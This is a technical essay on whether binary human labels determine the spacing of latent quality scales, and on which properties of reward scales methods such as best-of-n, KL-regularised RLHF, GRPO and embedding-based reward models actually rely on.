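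Suppose two sets of curves predict the same probability for every pattern of labels. By the theorem, the largest gap between the two sets, over all raters and all levels of quality, shrinks to zero as the number of raters grows.

The proof uses the share of yeses that a response gets from all the raters but one. With many raters, this share has little random noise, and it rises with quality, so it gives the response's quality percentile. The remaining rater's rate of yeses among responses with that share then gives the height of that rater's curve at that percentile.

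Douglas required every curve to run from 0 to 1 and its slope to stay within fixed limits all the way to the ends of the percentile scale. This excluded the usual models. The slope of a normal curve, for example, goes to zero or infinity at the ends unless the discrimination is 1 and the strictness is 0. The version by He covers normal and logistic curves whose parameters stay within bounds, as well as raters who sometimes pass even the worst response or fail the best.

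The theorem is about the raters' curves and takes the distribution of quality as given. It uses an even distribution for convenience, and any continuous distribution can be converted into that one. For responses at the 50th, 84th and 98th percentiles, the second gap in quality is less than half the first if quality is evenly distributed, but the two gaps are almost equal if it follows a bell curve. With suitable curves for the raters, both distributions predict the same labels, so even an unlimited number of raters would not show which spacing is right.

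Percentiles also depend on the batch of responses. And the theorem is about large numbers of raters per response, but the X-rays in Han and colleagues' data had five raters each, and many of the summaries that Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish analysed had one.

Many analysts assume both a logistic curve and a bell-shaped distribution. A poor fit to the labels can show that this combination is wrong, but not whether the error lies in the curve or the distribution.

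### How a stretch can reverse an average

The spacing between scores matters when we average them. Suppose policy A always produces responses with a quality of 1, while policy B produces responses at 0 and 1.8 equally often. A's mean is 1 and B's is 0.9. If we square every score, the responses stay in the same order because no score is negative, but B's mean rises to 1.62 while A's is still 1. If we also adjust the curves that relate quality to the raters' judgments, both scales predict the same labels, so the labels don't determine which policy is better on average.

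Pass rates can show the same disagreement. Under the Rasch model, a rater with strictness 1 would pass 50% of A's responses and 48% of B's, while a rater with strictness 2 would pass 27% of A's and 28% of B's. Each pass rate is the average quality on a scale defined by the rater's curve, and the stricter rater's curve gives more weight to differences near the top of the fitted scale.

No stretch can reverse the comparison if one policy's share of responses above each point on the scale is at least as large as the other's. Neither policy meets that condition here, because all of A's responses and only half of B's lie above 0.5, while half of B's and none of A's lie above 1.5.

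The amount of stretching needed to reverse the ranking depends on the example. Raising the scores to a power of 1.18 is enough to make B tie with A. If B's better responses were at 1.2 instead of 1.8, a tie would require a power of 3.8. Someone who thinks the fitted scale is roughly right could dismiss the second reversal but would find it hard to dismiss the first.

### The argument over happiness scales

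Economists have argued about the same problem in happiness surveys. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, consider answers in ordered categories such as "very", "pretty" and "not too happy". The usual method, ordered probit, assumes that happiness follows a bell curve in each group and estimates the group averages from the answers. Bond and Lang show that the ranking of two groups by average happiness is secure only if happiness varies equally within both.

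Suppose happiness is normally distributed in two groups, with mean μ = 0.2 and standard deviation σ = 1 in the first, and μ = 0 and σ = 1.5 in the second. Replacing each value *h* with e<sup>*h*</sup> changes a group's average to e<sup>μ + σ²/2</sup>. The averages become 2.01 and 3.08, so the second group now ranks as happier. The exponential stretches the top of the scale, which favours the more varied group. If the group with the higher mean were also the more varied one, −e<sup>−*h*</sup> would reverse the ranking by stretching the bottom instead. Any difference in spread, however small, allows a reversal if the stretch is strong enough. If the spreads are equal, the group with the higher mean has a larger share above every point, so no increasing transformation can reverse the ranking.

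Bond and Lang examined nine prominent areas of happiness research and reversed the standard results in all of them, using transformations they considered plausible. They also tested whether different groups use the answer categories in the same way, and consistently rejected the hypothesis that they do.

Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, accept that the issue is serious but dispute its extent. They test whether any order-preserving relabelling of the reported scores could reverse the result of an ordinary regression. If none could, they consider reversals like Bond and Lang's speculative. They also derive limits on how much relabelling can change the ratio of two effects.

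*A Happy Probability* (2024), a working paper from Oxford, argues that the useful question is how close happiness scales are to having equal steps. A scale could fall slightly short without any practical difference. This seems right in principle, and the powers of 1.18 and 3.8 in the policy example show why. But judging closeness requires evidence about the true spacing, which the answers alone don't supply.

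These surveys use graded answers from people. Bond and Lang's argument applies with more force to yes/no labels, because a single cutoff leaves each group's spread undetermined. Kaiser and Vendrik's reassurance doesn't carry over, because every yes/no dataset would pass their test, whatever its latent scale. Replacing 0 and 1 with any other two increasing numbers is an affine change, which can never reverse a difference in pass rates.

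### Does a Rasch model that fits give an interval scale?

Some users of the Rasch model claim that when the model fits, its scale has equal steps as a matter of fact and not by convention. Their argument comes from additive conjoint measurement, a theory Luce and Tukey published in 1964. It shows how to measure two quantities at once if their effects on an outcome are additive after some monotone transformation of that outcome. For binary labels, the outcome is the probability of a yes, and the two quantities are the quality of the response and the leniency of the rater.

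Suppose a lenient rater passes three responses 50%, 73% and 88% of the time, while a strict rater passes them 27%, 50% and 73% of the time. The lenient rater passes the worst response as often as the strict rater passes the middle one, so the improvement from worst to middle exactly offsets the switch to the strict rater. The improvement from middle to best also offsets it, since the lenient rater passes the middle response 73% of the time and the strict rater passes the best one equally often. The two improvements are therefore equal when measured against the change of rater, and this conclusion doesn't rely on the logistic curve.

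Additivity also has consequences that data can contradict. One of them is double cancellation, which this constructed table violates:

| | Strict rater | Medium rater | Lenient rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst response | 10% | 35% | 50% |
| Middle response | 30% | 45% | 70% |
| Best response | 60% | 65% | 80% |

If pass rates depended only on quality minus strictness, and rose with it, these results would be impossible. The medium rater passes the worst response more often than the strict rater passes the middle one (35% against 30%), so the strict and medium raters would have to differ more in strictness than the middle and worst responses differ in quality. The lenient rater passes the middle response more often than the medium rater passes the best one (70% against 65%), so the medium and lenient raters would have to differ more in strictness than the best and middle responses differ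 in quality. Together, these differences imply that the lenient rater should pass the worst response more often than the strict rater passes the best one, but the rates are 50% and 60%. This happens even though all three raters rank the responses in the same order, and the order of the raters from strict to lenient is the same for every response.

The psychologist Joel Michell argued in 2000 that psychometrics is "pathological science". According to the summary in Borsboom and Mellenbergh's *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological* (2004), Michell held that whether a psychological attribute has quantitative structure is an empirical question, but that psychometricians assume it does, never test the assumption and disguise the omission. He wanted them to test it with conditions such as double cancellation, and had earlier singled out the Rasch model for criticism.

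Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that the Rasch model is already a version of additive conjoint measurement that uses probabilities to allow for error. Its curves are parallel, so quality and strictness have additive effects. They also point out that researchers regularly reject item response models that fit badly. They concede that these tests never check the assumption of a quantitative attribute on its own, because a bad fit could also mean that the curve has the wrong shape or that the answers depend on more than one attribute. They consider this normal in science, where every test involves several hypotheses at once.

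They do accept Michell's criticism of researchers who add up item scores and call the total a measurement without justifying it. A developer who uses the fraction of criteria met as a measure of quality is open to the same criticism.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh's defence doesn't establish the strong claim for the Rasch model, and part of it weakens that claim. They argue that an attribute can be quantitative even if the curves cross, as they do for the raters with discriminations of 2 and 0.5 and a shared strictness of 0. One rater passes more of the good responses and the other passes more of the bad ones, so the effects of rater and response aren't additive. Both raters' labels still carry information about quality. Borsboom and Mellenbergh add that if attributes are real, perfectly parallel curves are extremely unlikely, because slopes can differ by any amount. Birnbaum's data from five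 school tests taken by 3,805 people support this, since the questions' correlations with the total score varied about five or more times as much as sampling error would explain.

The equal steps can also be reinterpreted even when the model fits well. Responses at 0, 1 and 2 on the usual Rasch scale are at 1, 2.72 and 7.39 on the exponential one, where each value is 2.72 times the one before. The data show that the two improvements are equivalent when measured against a change of rater, but not whether equivalent improvements are equal differences or equal ratios. *Solving Measurement Problems with the Rasch Model*, written by advocates of the model, starts from the difference between ability and difficulty. It then explains the exponential formula by the need to keep a probability between 0 and 1, which a normal curve would do just as well.

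The Rasch model, like the earlier models, infers distances from inconsistency in the labels. If raters became perfectly consistent, the quality of the responses would be unchanged, but the labels would no longer provide evidence of equal steps. It is therefore more natural to read the fitted distances as measures of how reliably raters can tell responses apart than as differences in quality.

### Evidence about the spacing

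Testing for double cancellation, or for whether raters' curves cross, could settle part of the dispute by showing that no additive scale exists. These tests require a pass rate for every combination of rater and response, but a person can't usefully label the same response hundreds of times. A developer could instead group raters of similar strictness and responses of similar quality. With 400 independent labels in each of the nine cells of the table above (3,600 in total), the standard error of each pass rate would be at most 2.5 percentage points, which would still leave the table's 5-point differences uncertain. Differences among the raters or responses within a cell could also create small violations or hide them.

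Fixing the ends of the scale by definition doesn't settle the spacing between them. *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (Choi, 2026) analyses a model in which 0 means a person would fail every task in a domain and 1 means they would succeed at all of them. In three simulations, the model measured no better than ordinary item response models. When Choi reanalysed answers to the LSAT, the American law school admission test, people with perfect scores came out at 67%, 75% or 100% of mastery, depending on the estimation method.

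More yes/no labels of the same kind could show that another curve predicts labels better, but testing whether equal steps on the scale are equal steps in quality requires evidence about the size of improvements. For instance, a developer could ask people whether revising the worst of three responses into the middle one helped more than revising the middle one into the best. If most people said it did, although the two steps were equal on the Rasch scale, the model could still predict every pass rate correctly, but its distances would be wrong for deciding which revision improved quality more.

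## Which properties of the scale does policy training use?

Binary labels don't determine the zero or the unit of a reward scale, and the spacing between rewards depends on an assumed curve. Some training methods don't use these properties. To find out which ones a method uses, we can change the rewards and check whether the method still produces the same policy.

### Choosing the best of several samples

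The simplest way to use a reward model is to sample *n* responses to each prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, without changing the policy. The choice stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the rewards, even if the transformation differs between prompts.

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact effect of best-of-*n* sampling when no two responses tie. If a response scores higher than a fraction *u* of the policy's responses to the prompt, choosing the best of *n* multiplies its probability by *nu*<sup>*n*−1</sup>. With *n* = 4, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 2.9 times as likely and one at the median becomes half as likely, whatever their reward values are.

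Spacing does matter if the reward is a sum of scores. Suppose one response scores 3 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness, and another scores 1 and 2. The first wins by 4 to 3, but if we triple the harmlessness scores, the second wins by 7 to 6.

### Maximising the average reward

If a policy could choose its response to each prompt independently of the others, it would maximise its average reward by always giving the best response. Training would then need only a scale that identifies the best response to each prompt.

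Real policies use the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that improves some answers may worsen others. Training must weigh the gains against the losses, which requires an interval scale. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant preserves the ranking of policies by average reward, but stretching the scale nonlinearly can reverse it, as it did for policies A and B in the previous section.

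Adding a different constant to the rewards for each prompt also doesn't change how policies compare. If half the prompts ask for poems, adding 10 to the reward of every response to them raises every policy's average by 5. Policy training therefore doesn't need these constants, which choices between responses to the same prompt can't identify. The sizes of reward differences must still be comparable across prompts.

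### Training with a penalty for leaving the starting policy

RLHF usually includes such a penalty. If π<sub>ref</sub> is the starting policy, training on one prompt maximises

Σ π(*y*)*r*(*y*) − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)).

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets the strength of this penalty.

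To find the best policy, define

π\*(*y*) = π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)e<sup>*r*(*y*)/β</sup> / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives *r*(*y*) = β log(π\*(*y*)/π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)) + β log *Z*. If we substitute this into the objective, π<sub>ref</sub> cancels and leaves

β log *Z* − β Σ π(*y*) log(π(*y*)/π\*(*y*)).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is never negative and is zero only when they are equal. The optimum is therefore π\*, which is proportional to π<sub>ref</sub>·exp(*r*/β).

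For two responses, the formula implies

π\*(A)/π\*(B) = (π<sub>ref</sub>(A)/π<sub>ref</sub>(B)) × e<sup>(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)/β</sup>.

Policy training uses only the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of their rewards has no effect. Changing the unit of the scale does affect the trained policy. Suppose a policy starts with two equally likely responses whose rewards differ by 1, and β is 1. After training, their probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. If the rewards are rescaled to differ by 2, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12. Halving β has the same effect as doubling the rewards, so a developer who tries several values of β and keeps the best is also choosing the unit.

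With Bradley-Terry rewards and β = 1, the 0.73 is also the share of annotators who would choose the better response. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) describes the optimum as a weighted geometric average of the starting policy and the probabilities that people would choose each response. If the annotators' judgments were twice as noisy, the fitted gap would be 0.5 and the better response would end at a probability of 0.62. So for the same responses, the policy moves further when the annotators are more consistent.

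Policy training also uses the spacing between rewards. If three responses start out equally likely and have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, their probabilities after training are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Raising the middle reward to 1.5 keeps the order the same but changes the probabilities to 0.08, 0.35 and 0.57.

Other penalties change the formula but keep some of its properties. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) gives the optimal policy when the penalty is an *f*-divergence, one of a family of measures of the distance between two policies. The optimal policy depends on the reward minus a number that training sets separately for each prompt, so adding a constant to all the rewards for one prompt still doesn't change it.

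Changing the penalty can also act like changing the spacing. *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) considers a penalty that swaps π and π<sub>ref</sub> in the KL divergence. This has the same effect as keeping the usual penalty and stretching the upper part of the reward scale. With the swapped penalty, the responses with rewards 0, 1 and 2 end up with probabilities of about 0.13, 0.22 and 0.65. The best is 2.9 times as likely as the middle one, which is 1.7 times as likely as the worst, although the rewards are equally spaced. Under the usual penalty, both ratios are 2.7. Even if a developer knew the true spacing, how much each gap in reward affects the policy would still depend on the penalty.

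### Policies that make several decisions

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward don't matter for a policy that makes a sequence of decisions, each affecting later situations. If the policy only has to be optimal, the reward can change in any way that keeps the same actions best in every situation.

Policies that choose better actions more often, but not always, stay the same under fewer changes to the reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that two kinds of change do not affect them. Potential shaping adds a bonus for entering a situation and subtracts it on leaving, after adjusting for any discounting of later rewards. In a one-step task, this means adding a constant for each prompt. Redistribution changes the rewards of an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Multiplying every reward by 2 does change these policies, because it makes them favour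 the better actions more strongly.

Redistribution is safe only while the environment stays the same. Suppose an action leads equally often to outcomes worth 0 and 2. Setting both to 1 leaves the action's expected reward unchanged. But if the action always led to the second outcome in a new environment, the original reward would give it 2 and the redistributed reward would give it 1. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the effects of actions change, a reward that was adequate in training may provide no information about the value of those actions.

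They also compare these tolerances with what different kinds of data reveal about the reward. Comparisons with logistic noise provide enough information to find an optimal policy. Noiseless comparisons don't if outcomes are random, because choosing between a risky action and a safe one requires knowing their average rewards. Choices between lotteries over outcomes determine total rewards up to an affine change, which is enough to rank every policy by its average reward.

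Most of the above concerns exactly optimal policies. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical algorithms may not find an optimal policy, so it may be prudent to preserve the ranking of all policies, not just which is best. This requirement is stronger and closer to what training a language model involves.

### GRPO and the removal of each prompt's mean and spread

Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, samples a group of responses to each prompt. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward, then dividing the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

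Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give advantages of −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and so do rewards of 10, 30 and 50. The reward scale can therefore have a different zero and unit for each prompt. But a nonlinear distortion of the scale changes the advantages. Rewards of 0, 1 and 4 give −0.98, −0.39 and 1.37, so training discourages the middle response instead of treating it as neutral.

Vojnovic and Yun show that in groups of two, the better response always gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1, so even the spacing of the rewards doesn't matter, only their order. In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation has the same effect as multiplying β by it, so the penalty weakens as a policy settles on responses with similar rewards. If developers leave out the division, the reward term becomes like that of ordinary RLHF, and the unit matters again.

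Developers can also use a yes/no label directly as a reward of 1 or 0. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) derives the advantages when the label comes from an automatic check of correctness, such as whether a program passes its tests. If a share *p* of the responses to a prompt pass, each passing response gets an advantage of √((1 − *p*)/*p*) and each failing one gets −√(*p*/(1 − *p*)). These advantages are 3 and −0.33 when 10% pass, and 0.33 and −3 when 90% pass. If all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero.

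The size of a two-valued reward makes no difference. *Video-ToC* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions about videos, considers giving larger rewards for questions that need more reasoning, but notes that GRPO would cancel the increase.

Consider a prompt with two equally likely responses, one that always passes and one that always fails. With a plain 0/1 reward and β = 1, training raises the probability of the passing response to 0.73, as in the earlier example. Mroueh's version of GRPO recalculates the advantages after each round of training, and the probability reaches 0.88, 0.96 and 0.99 after the first three rounds. Vojnovic and Yun analyse the penalty as the original algorithm computes it, which behaves more like the swapped KL divergence, and their formula gives 0.85. In their analysis, the size of the reward gap has no effect when there are two possible answers and the groups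 are large.

Human verdicts add noise that an automatic check doesn't have, and GRPO doesn't remove its effect. Suppose two equally common responses pass 80% and 40% of the time, so the prompt's overall pass rate is 60%. In a large group with one verdict per response, their average advantages are about 0.41 and −0.41. If less consistent judges passed them 70% and 50% of the time, the advantages would halve.

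GRPO also changes how much each prompt counts. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) writes the objective as a contrast between passing and failing responses. GRPO multiplies this contrast by √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the prompt's pass rate, so a prompt with a 50% pass rate gets five times the weight of one with a 99% pass rate. With a plain 0/1 reward, the multiplier would be *p*(1 − *p*), and the prompt with the 50% pass rate would get 25 times the weight.

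Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, work out what several methods maximise, leaving out the penalty, when crowd workers or automatic checkers label answers as good or bad. The basic algorithm, REINFORCE, maximises the average of each prompt's pass rate, *p*. Training only on answers that passed maximises roughly the average of log *p*, and GRPO maximises roughly the average of arcsin √*p*. Under GRPO, raising one prompt's pass rate from 90% to 100% counts 3.2 times as much as raising another's from 50% to 60%. The two gains count equally under REINFORCE, and the gain from 50% to 60% counts more under the logarithm.

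All these objectives favour the same policy if there is only one prompt, or if the policy is flexible enough to pass every time on every prompt. Otherwise, Davis and Recht say, it is hard to predict the effect of choosing one objective over another, and they see no reason to prefer any of the transformations to the plain pass rate.

### When each prompt has its own unit

When rewards are fitted to choices, judgment noise sets their unit, so the unit can differ between prompts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likens using one Bradley-Terry scale for prompts from different domains to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker.

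Suppose half the prompts ask for poems and half ask factual questions, and the policy can write in a detailed or a concise style. On a common scale of quality, the detailed style improves poems by 2 and makes factual answers worse by 1. The noise in an annotator's impression of each response has a standard deviation of 2 for poems and 0.5 for factual answers. Under Thurstone's model with independent noise, 76% of annotators prefer the detailed poem and 92% prefer the concise factual answer.

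| Effect of the detailed style | Poems | Factual answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality on a common scale | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |
| Fitted reward, in units of noise | +1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Difference in GRPO advantage, groups of two | +2 | −2 | 0 |

If the policy has to use one style for every prompt, the detailed style is the better choice, but the fitted rewards favour the concise one. GRPO favours neither style, because it replaces the hidden unit with the spread of rewards in each group. That spread isn't a common unit of quality either. Collecting more choices within each kind of prompt would only confirm the 76% and the 92%.

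The damage is smaller if the policy can choose a style for each prompt. With a KL penalty coefficient of β = 1 and both styles equally likely at the start, the fitted rewards lead it to write detailed poems 73% of the time and detailed factual answers 12% of the time. With rewards on the common scale, the figures would be 88% and 27%. Both shifts are in the right direction, but the shift is too small for poems and too large for factual answers.

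A language model is somewhere between these extremes. It can recognise a request for a poem, but an update that makes poems more detailed may also change its answers to other prompts. How often the hidden units change the outcome depends on how strongly different prompts compete, which can't be inferred from the labels.

Balashankar and colleagues found that the distribution of rewards varies between prompts. They trained a reward model on binary human choices about helpfulness, then scored 100 responses to each of 10 prompts. For most prompts, the scores were far from evenly spaced by rank, and the degree of unevenness differed between prompts. They call this miscalibration, but uneven scores aren't necessarily wrong, since a prompt may have many mediocre answers and a few excellent ones. The data don't distinguish real differences in quality from differences in the scale's unit or distortions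 by the reward model.

Asking people to compare responses to different prompts would link the prompts' scales. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds theoretical advantages in such comparisons because responses to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, which makes them easier to compare. This assumes that people can compare a poem with a factual answer as easily as with another poem.

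### Choosing a transformation on purpose

Since the labels don't determine the spacing, some researchers choose it to suit the goal of training. In *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) want the policy to produce responses that people would call good, so their target policy is proportional to π<sub>ref</sub> times a power of the probability that a response is good. Comparing this target with π<sub>ref</sub>·exp(*r*/β) shows that the reward should be the logarithm of that probability.

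For a model trained on yes/no verdicts, the reward is then log P(yes). Choices provide no such probability, so Wang and colleagues define a good response as one that people would prefer to a reference response for the same prompt. The transformed reward is

log σ(*r* − *r*<sub>reference</sub>),

where σ is the logistic curve.

This transformation greatly reduces the effect of differences between very good responses. Suppose people prefer one response to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With Bradley-Terry rewards and β = 1, training multiplies the policy's odds of giving the second response rather than the first by 10. With the transformed reward, it multiplies them by only 1.01. The fitted scale is least reliable in this range, so the smaller effect seems sensible even to someone who doesn't share Wang and colleagues' definition of the goal.

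They tested the method with reward models they trained on binary human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, the reference was the estimated 85th percentile of the starting policy's rewards on each prompt. The transformed reward gave better results than the original at every distance from the starting policy, though AI models rather than people judged the results.

Subtracting the reference without the logarithm made no difference, as the formula for the optimum predicts. Applying the logarithm without subtracting a reference for each prompt made the results worse. Choices don't determine the constant added to each prompt's rewards. This constant is harmless in ordinary training, but it matters after a nonlinear transformation because it determines which part of the curve the prompt's responses fall on. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves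 a related result about groups of users whose rewards each include an unknown constant. Under weak assumptions, only an affine rule for combining their rewards gives a ranking that doesn't depend on those constants.

Percentiles avoid the problem of unknown constants. Balashankar and colleagues replace each reward with the share of the starting policy's responses that it beats on the same prompt. Monotone changes to the reward don't affect this percentile, so the reward model only has to order the responses correctly. They then transform the percentile to suit how the model will be used. If users will see the best of four samples, a steep exponential that emphasises the top percentiles works well. If an attacker will keep the worst of four, the transformation should emphasise the bottom percentiles. In tests with AI judges, the trained model's win rate against the starting model was up to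 8 percentage points higher with this method than with the best existing one.

*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses percentiles for a different reason. Percentiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1 on every prompt, so the normalising number *Z* is always β(e<sup>1/β</sup> − 1). Because *Z* is known, the model can be trained on single responses with a simple regression. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward was the share of tests passed, the trained model passed 32.7% of tests on average, compared with 30.2% for the best alternative. That reward involved no human judgment, so the result shows that the method can work but doesn't show whether percentiles space human judgments correctly.

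Percentiles also give every prompt the same range of rewards, however much its responses differ in quality. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the best response relative to the median one by about 148, even if all the responses are nearly equally good. To concentrate training on prompts with more to gain, a developer needs to know how large the differences in quality are. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) recommends collecting this information directly from people.

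Changing the training objective can also amount to transforming the reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) proves that rewarding a policy for the best of *k* responses gives the same optimal policy as ordinary training, with the same penalty, on a particular monotone transformation of the reward. With *k* = 4, the transformation halves small reward gaps near the optimal policy's median reward and multiplies those near its 90th percentile by 2.9.

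### The scale each method requires

The table assumes that β and the set of prompts stay fixed.

| Method | Changes that leave the result alone | Scale it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Best of *n* samples | Any monotone change, separately for each prompt | Order within each prompt |
| Average reward, fully flexible policy | Any change that keeps the same responses best | The best response to each prompt |
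| Average reward, limited policy | One multiplier for all prompts and a constant per prompt | Interval scale with a common unit across prompts |
| Average reward with a KL penalty | A constant per prompt | Interval scale with a common unit, set relative to β |
| GRPO, groups of two | Any monotone change, separately for each prompt | Order within each prompt |
| GRPO, larger groups | A separate affine change for each prompt | Interval scale within each prompt |
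| GRPO on a 0/1 reward | Any two values that keep yes above no | No latent scale, only the verdicts |
| Percentile reward with a KL penalty | Any monotone change, separately for each prompt | Order within each prompt |
| Log-sigmoid reward with a KL penalty | A constant per prompt, if the reference shifts with it | Interval scale with a fixed unit and a reference response for each prompt |

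## How do embedding-based reward models get a continuous score from binary labels?

The methods described so far need many verdicts on each response or rater, or many choices between the same responses, and reward learning rarely has them. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) points out that annotators usually compare each response only once. A dataset with *N* responses then has only *N*/2 comparisons, but estimating *N* separate scores from random comparisons takes at least on the order of *N* log *N*. By contrast, a public chatbot leaderboard has 1.7 million comparisons of 130 language models, or about 26,000 for each model.

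Embedding-based reward models calculate each score from features of the response, so a label on one response also counts as evidence about similar responses. Without this shared evidence, a single label would push a response's score to plus or minus infinity.

### From text to a number

The usual construction works as follows:

1. A language model reads the prompt and response and produces an embedding. In *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025), this is a list of 2,048 numbers.
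2. A score head turns the embedding into one number, *r*. A linear head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. A small neural network can also capture curves and interactions between features, and the one in *Reusing Embeddings* has fewer than 600,000 parameters.
3. A logistic curve σ turns scores into the predicted probability of a label. This is σ(*r*) for a yes, and σ(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>) for a choice of A over B.
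4. Training adjusts the weights to make the observed labels as probable as possible.

Developers often also train the language model that produces the embedding, which takes much more compute. With 10,000 labelled pairs, *Reusing Embeddings* reports that training a small network on fixed embeddings took 28 seconds on a CPU, while adapting a two-billion-parameter language model took 79 minutes on a GPU. The small network did as well or better when labels were few or unreliable. On a helpfulness dataset, the adapted language model gained more from additional and cleaner labels and performed better once it had them. An existing reward model supplied all the labels in these tests, so the comparison may turn out differently with human labels.

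### An example with two features

The features in a real embedding have no names, but for clarity, suppose we record whether an answer names a source and whether it addresses the question directly. People judge 4,000 answers, 1,000 for each combination of these two features, and only one person judges each answer.

| Names a source | Direct | Share of yes verdicts | Log-odds of a yes |
|---|---|---|---|
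| No | No | 27% | −1 |
| Yes | No | 50% | 0 |
| No | Yes | 73% | 1 |
| Yes | Yes | 88% | 2 |

If we write *x*<sub>1</sub> and *x*<sub>2</sub> for the two features, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, the linear head that fits this table is

*r* = *x*<sub>1</sub> + 2*x*<sub>2</sub> − 1.

Each answer has only one binary label, but the scores are still continuous because the thousand answers in each row serve as a thousand judgments of one answer. Differences in quality within a row count as noise because the features don't capture them.

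The head can also score answers that nobody has judged. An answer that is half direct and half sourced gets a score of 0.5 and a predicted pass rate of 62%. This prediction assumes that the score rises in a straight line as a feature goes from 0 to 1. Nothing in the table supports the prediction, since every labelled answer had features of 0 or 1. If the features took many values, we could use the labels to test the assumption.

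Choices between two answers give the same weights, though the constant −1 cancels because it is part of both scores. If two answers differ only in that one names a source, the model predicts that 73% of people will choose the one that does. If they differ only in that one is more direct, it predicts that 88% will choose the direct one.

### When labels determine the weights

Suppose two linear heads, with weights *w* and *w*′ and constants *b* and *b*′, predict the same probability of a yes for every embedding *x* in the data. Their scores must then be equal:

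(*w* − *w*′)·*x* + (*b* − *b*′) = 0.

If no feature is a fixed weighted sum of the others plus a constant, this can hold for every embedding only when the two heads are identical. For choices, the same argument applies to the differences between the embeddings of compared responses, which must span the embedding space.

If instead direct answers always named a source and indirect ones never did, the data would contain only the first and last rows of the table. Weights of 1 and 2 would fit these rows, but so would weights of 3 and 0, or 0 and 3. These weights give different pass rates for an answer that names a source but isn't direct. The rate is 50% with weights of 1 and 2, and 88% with weights of 3 and 0.

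Ordinary preference data cannot identify the weights of features that depend only on the prompt. If both responses in every pair answer the same prompt, a feature such as "the prompt asks for a poem" is the same for both and cancels. These unidentified weights correspond to the unknown constant for each prompt. The head applies the same weights to response features for every prompt, and this modeling assumption puts all prompts on a common unit.

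The link function also has to be right. A normal curve fitted to the first three rows of the table predicts a pass rate of 89% in the fourth, while the logistic curve predicts 88%. Telling the two curves apart would take many thousands of labels.

Finally, the noise must not depend on the response. Suppose the noise in people's judgments is twice as large for direct answers as for indirect ones, with the true qualities still at −1, 0, 1 and 2. The log-odds in the last two rows fall to 0.5 and 1, and the pass rates to 62% and 73%. Naming a source then seems to matter half as much for direct answers as for indirect ones. No linear head fits all four log-odds exactly. A more flexible head would, but its scores would be quality divided by noise, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the scores measure quality.

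If training also changes the encoder, the weights can't be interpreted on their own, because doubling every feature and halving every weight leaves the scores unchanged. The scores can still be identified, and policy training uses only those.

### Does the method find the true reward?

Sun, Shen and Ton give conditions under which a neural network fitted to choices recovers the reward. In their model, each response has a fixed value, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the response with the higher total. The choice looks random only because we don't know which annotator we will get. The result is the Bradley-Terry model if the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, and Thurstone's model if it follows a normal distribution.

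Calculating scores from features is an old solution to sparse comparisons. Sun and colleagues trace it to Springall, who in 1973 modeled each competitor's strength as a weighted sum of known characteristics. An analyst can then use a new sports team's players or funding to rate it before its first match.

Their theorem covers a neural network in place of the weighted sum. It assumes that:

- the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding;
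- choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, and few pairs are so unequal that nearly everyone makes the same choice;
- the network has a suitable size and bounded weights, and training comes close to the best possible fit.

As the number of labelled pairs grows, the predicted choice probabilities then approach the true ones, so differences in fitted reward approach the true differences over most of the embedding space. Sun and colleagues summarise this as convergence to the real reward up to an additive constant.

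The "real reward" here is measured in units of the noise, because the model fixes the spread of annotators' biases at a standard value. The guarantee also applies only to pairs like those in the training data, so if both responses in each pair answer the same prompt, the additive constant can still differ between prompts.

The theorem says little about realistic amounts of data. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound on the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks in proportion to

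*n*<sup>−(1+α)β/((1+α)β+*d*)</sup>,

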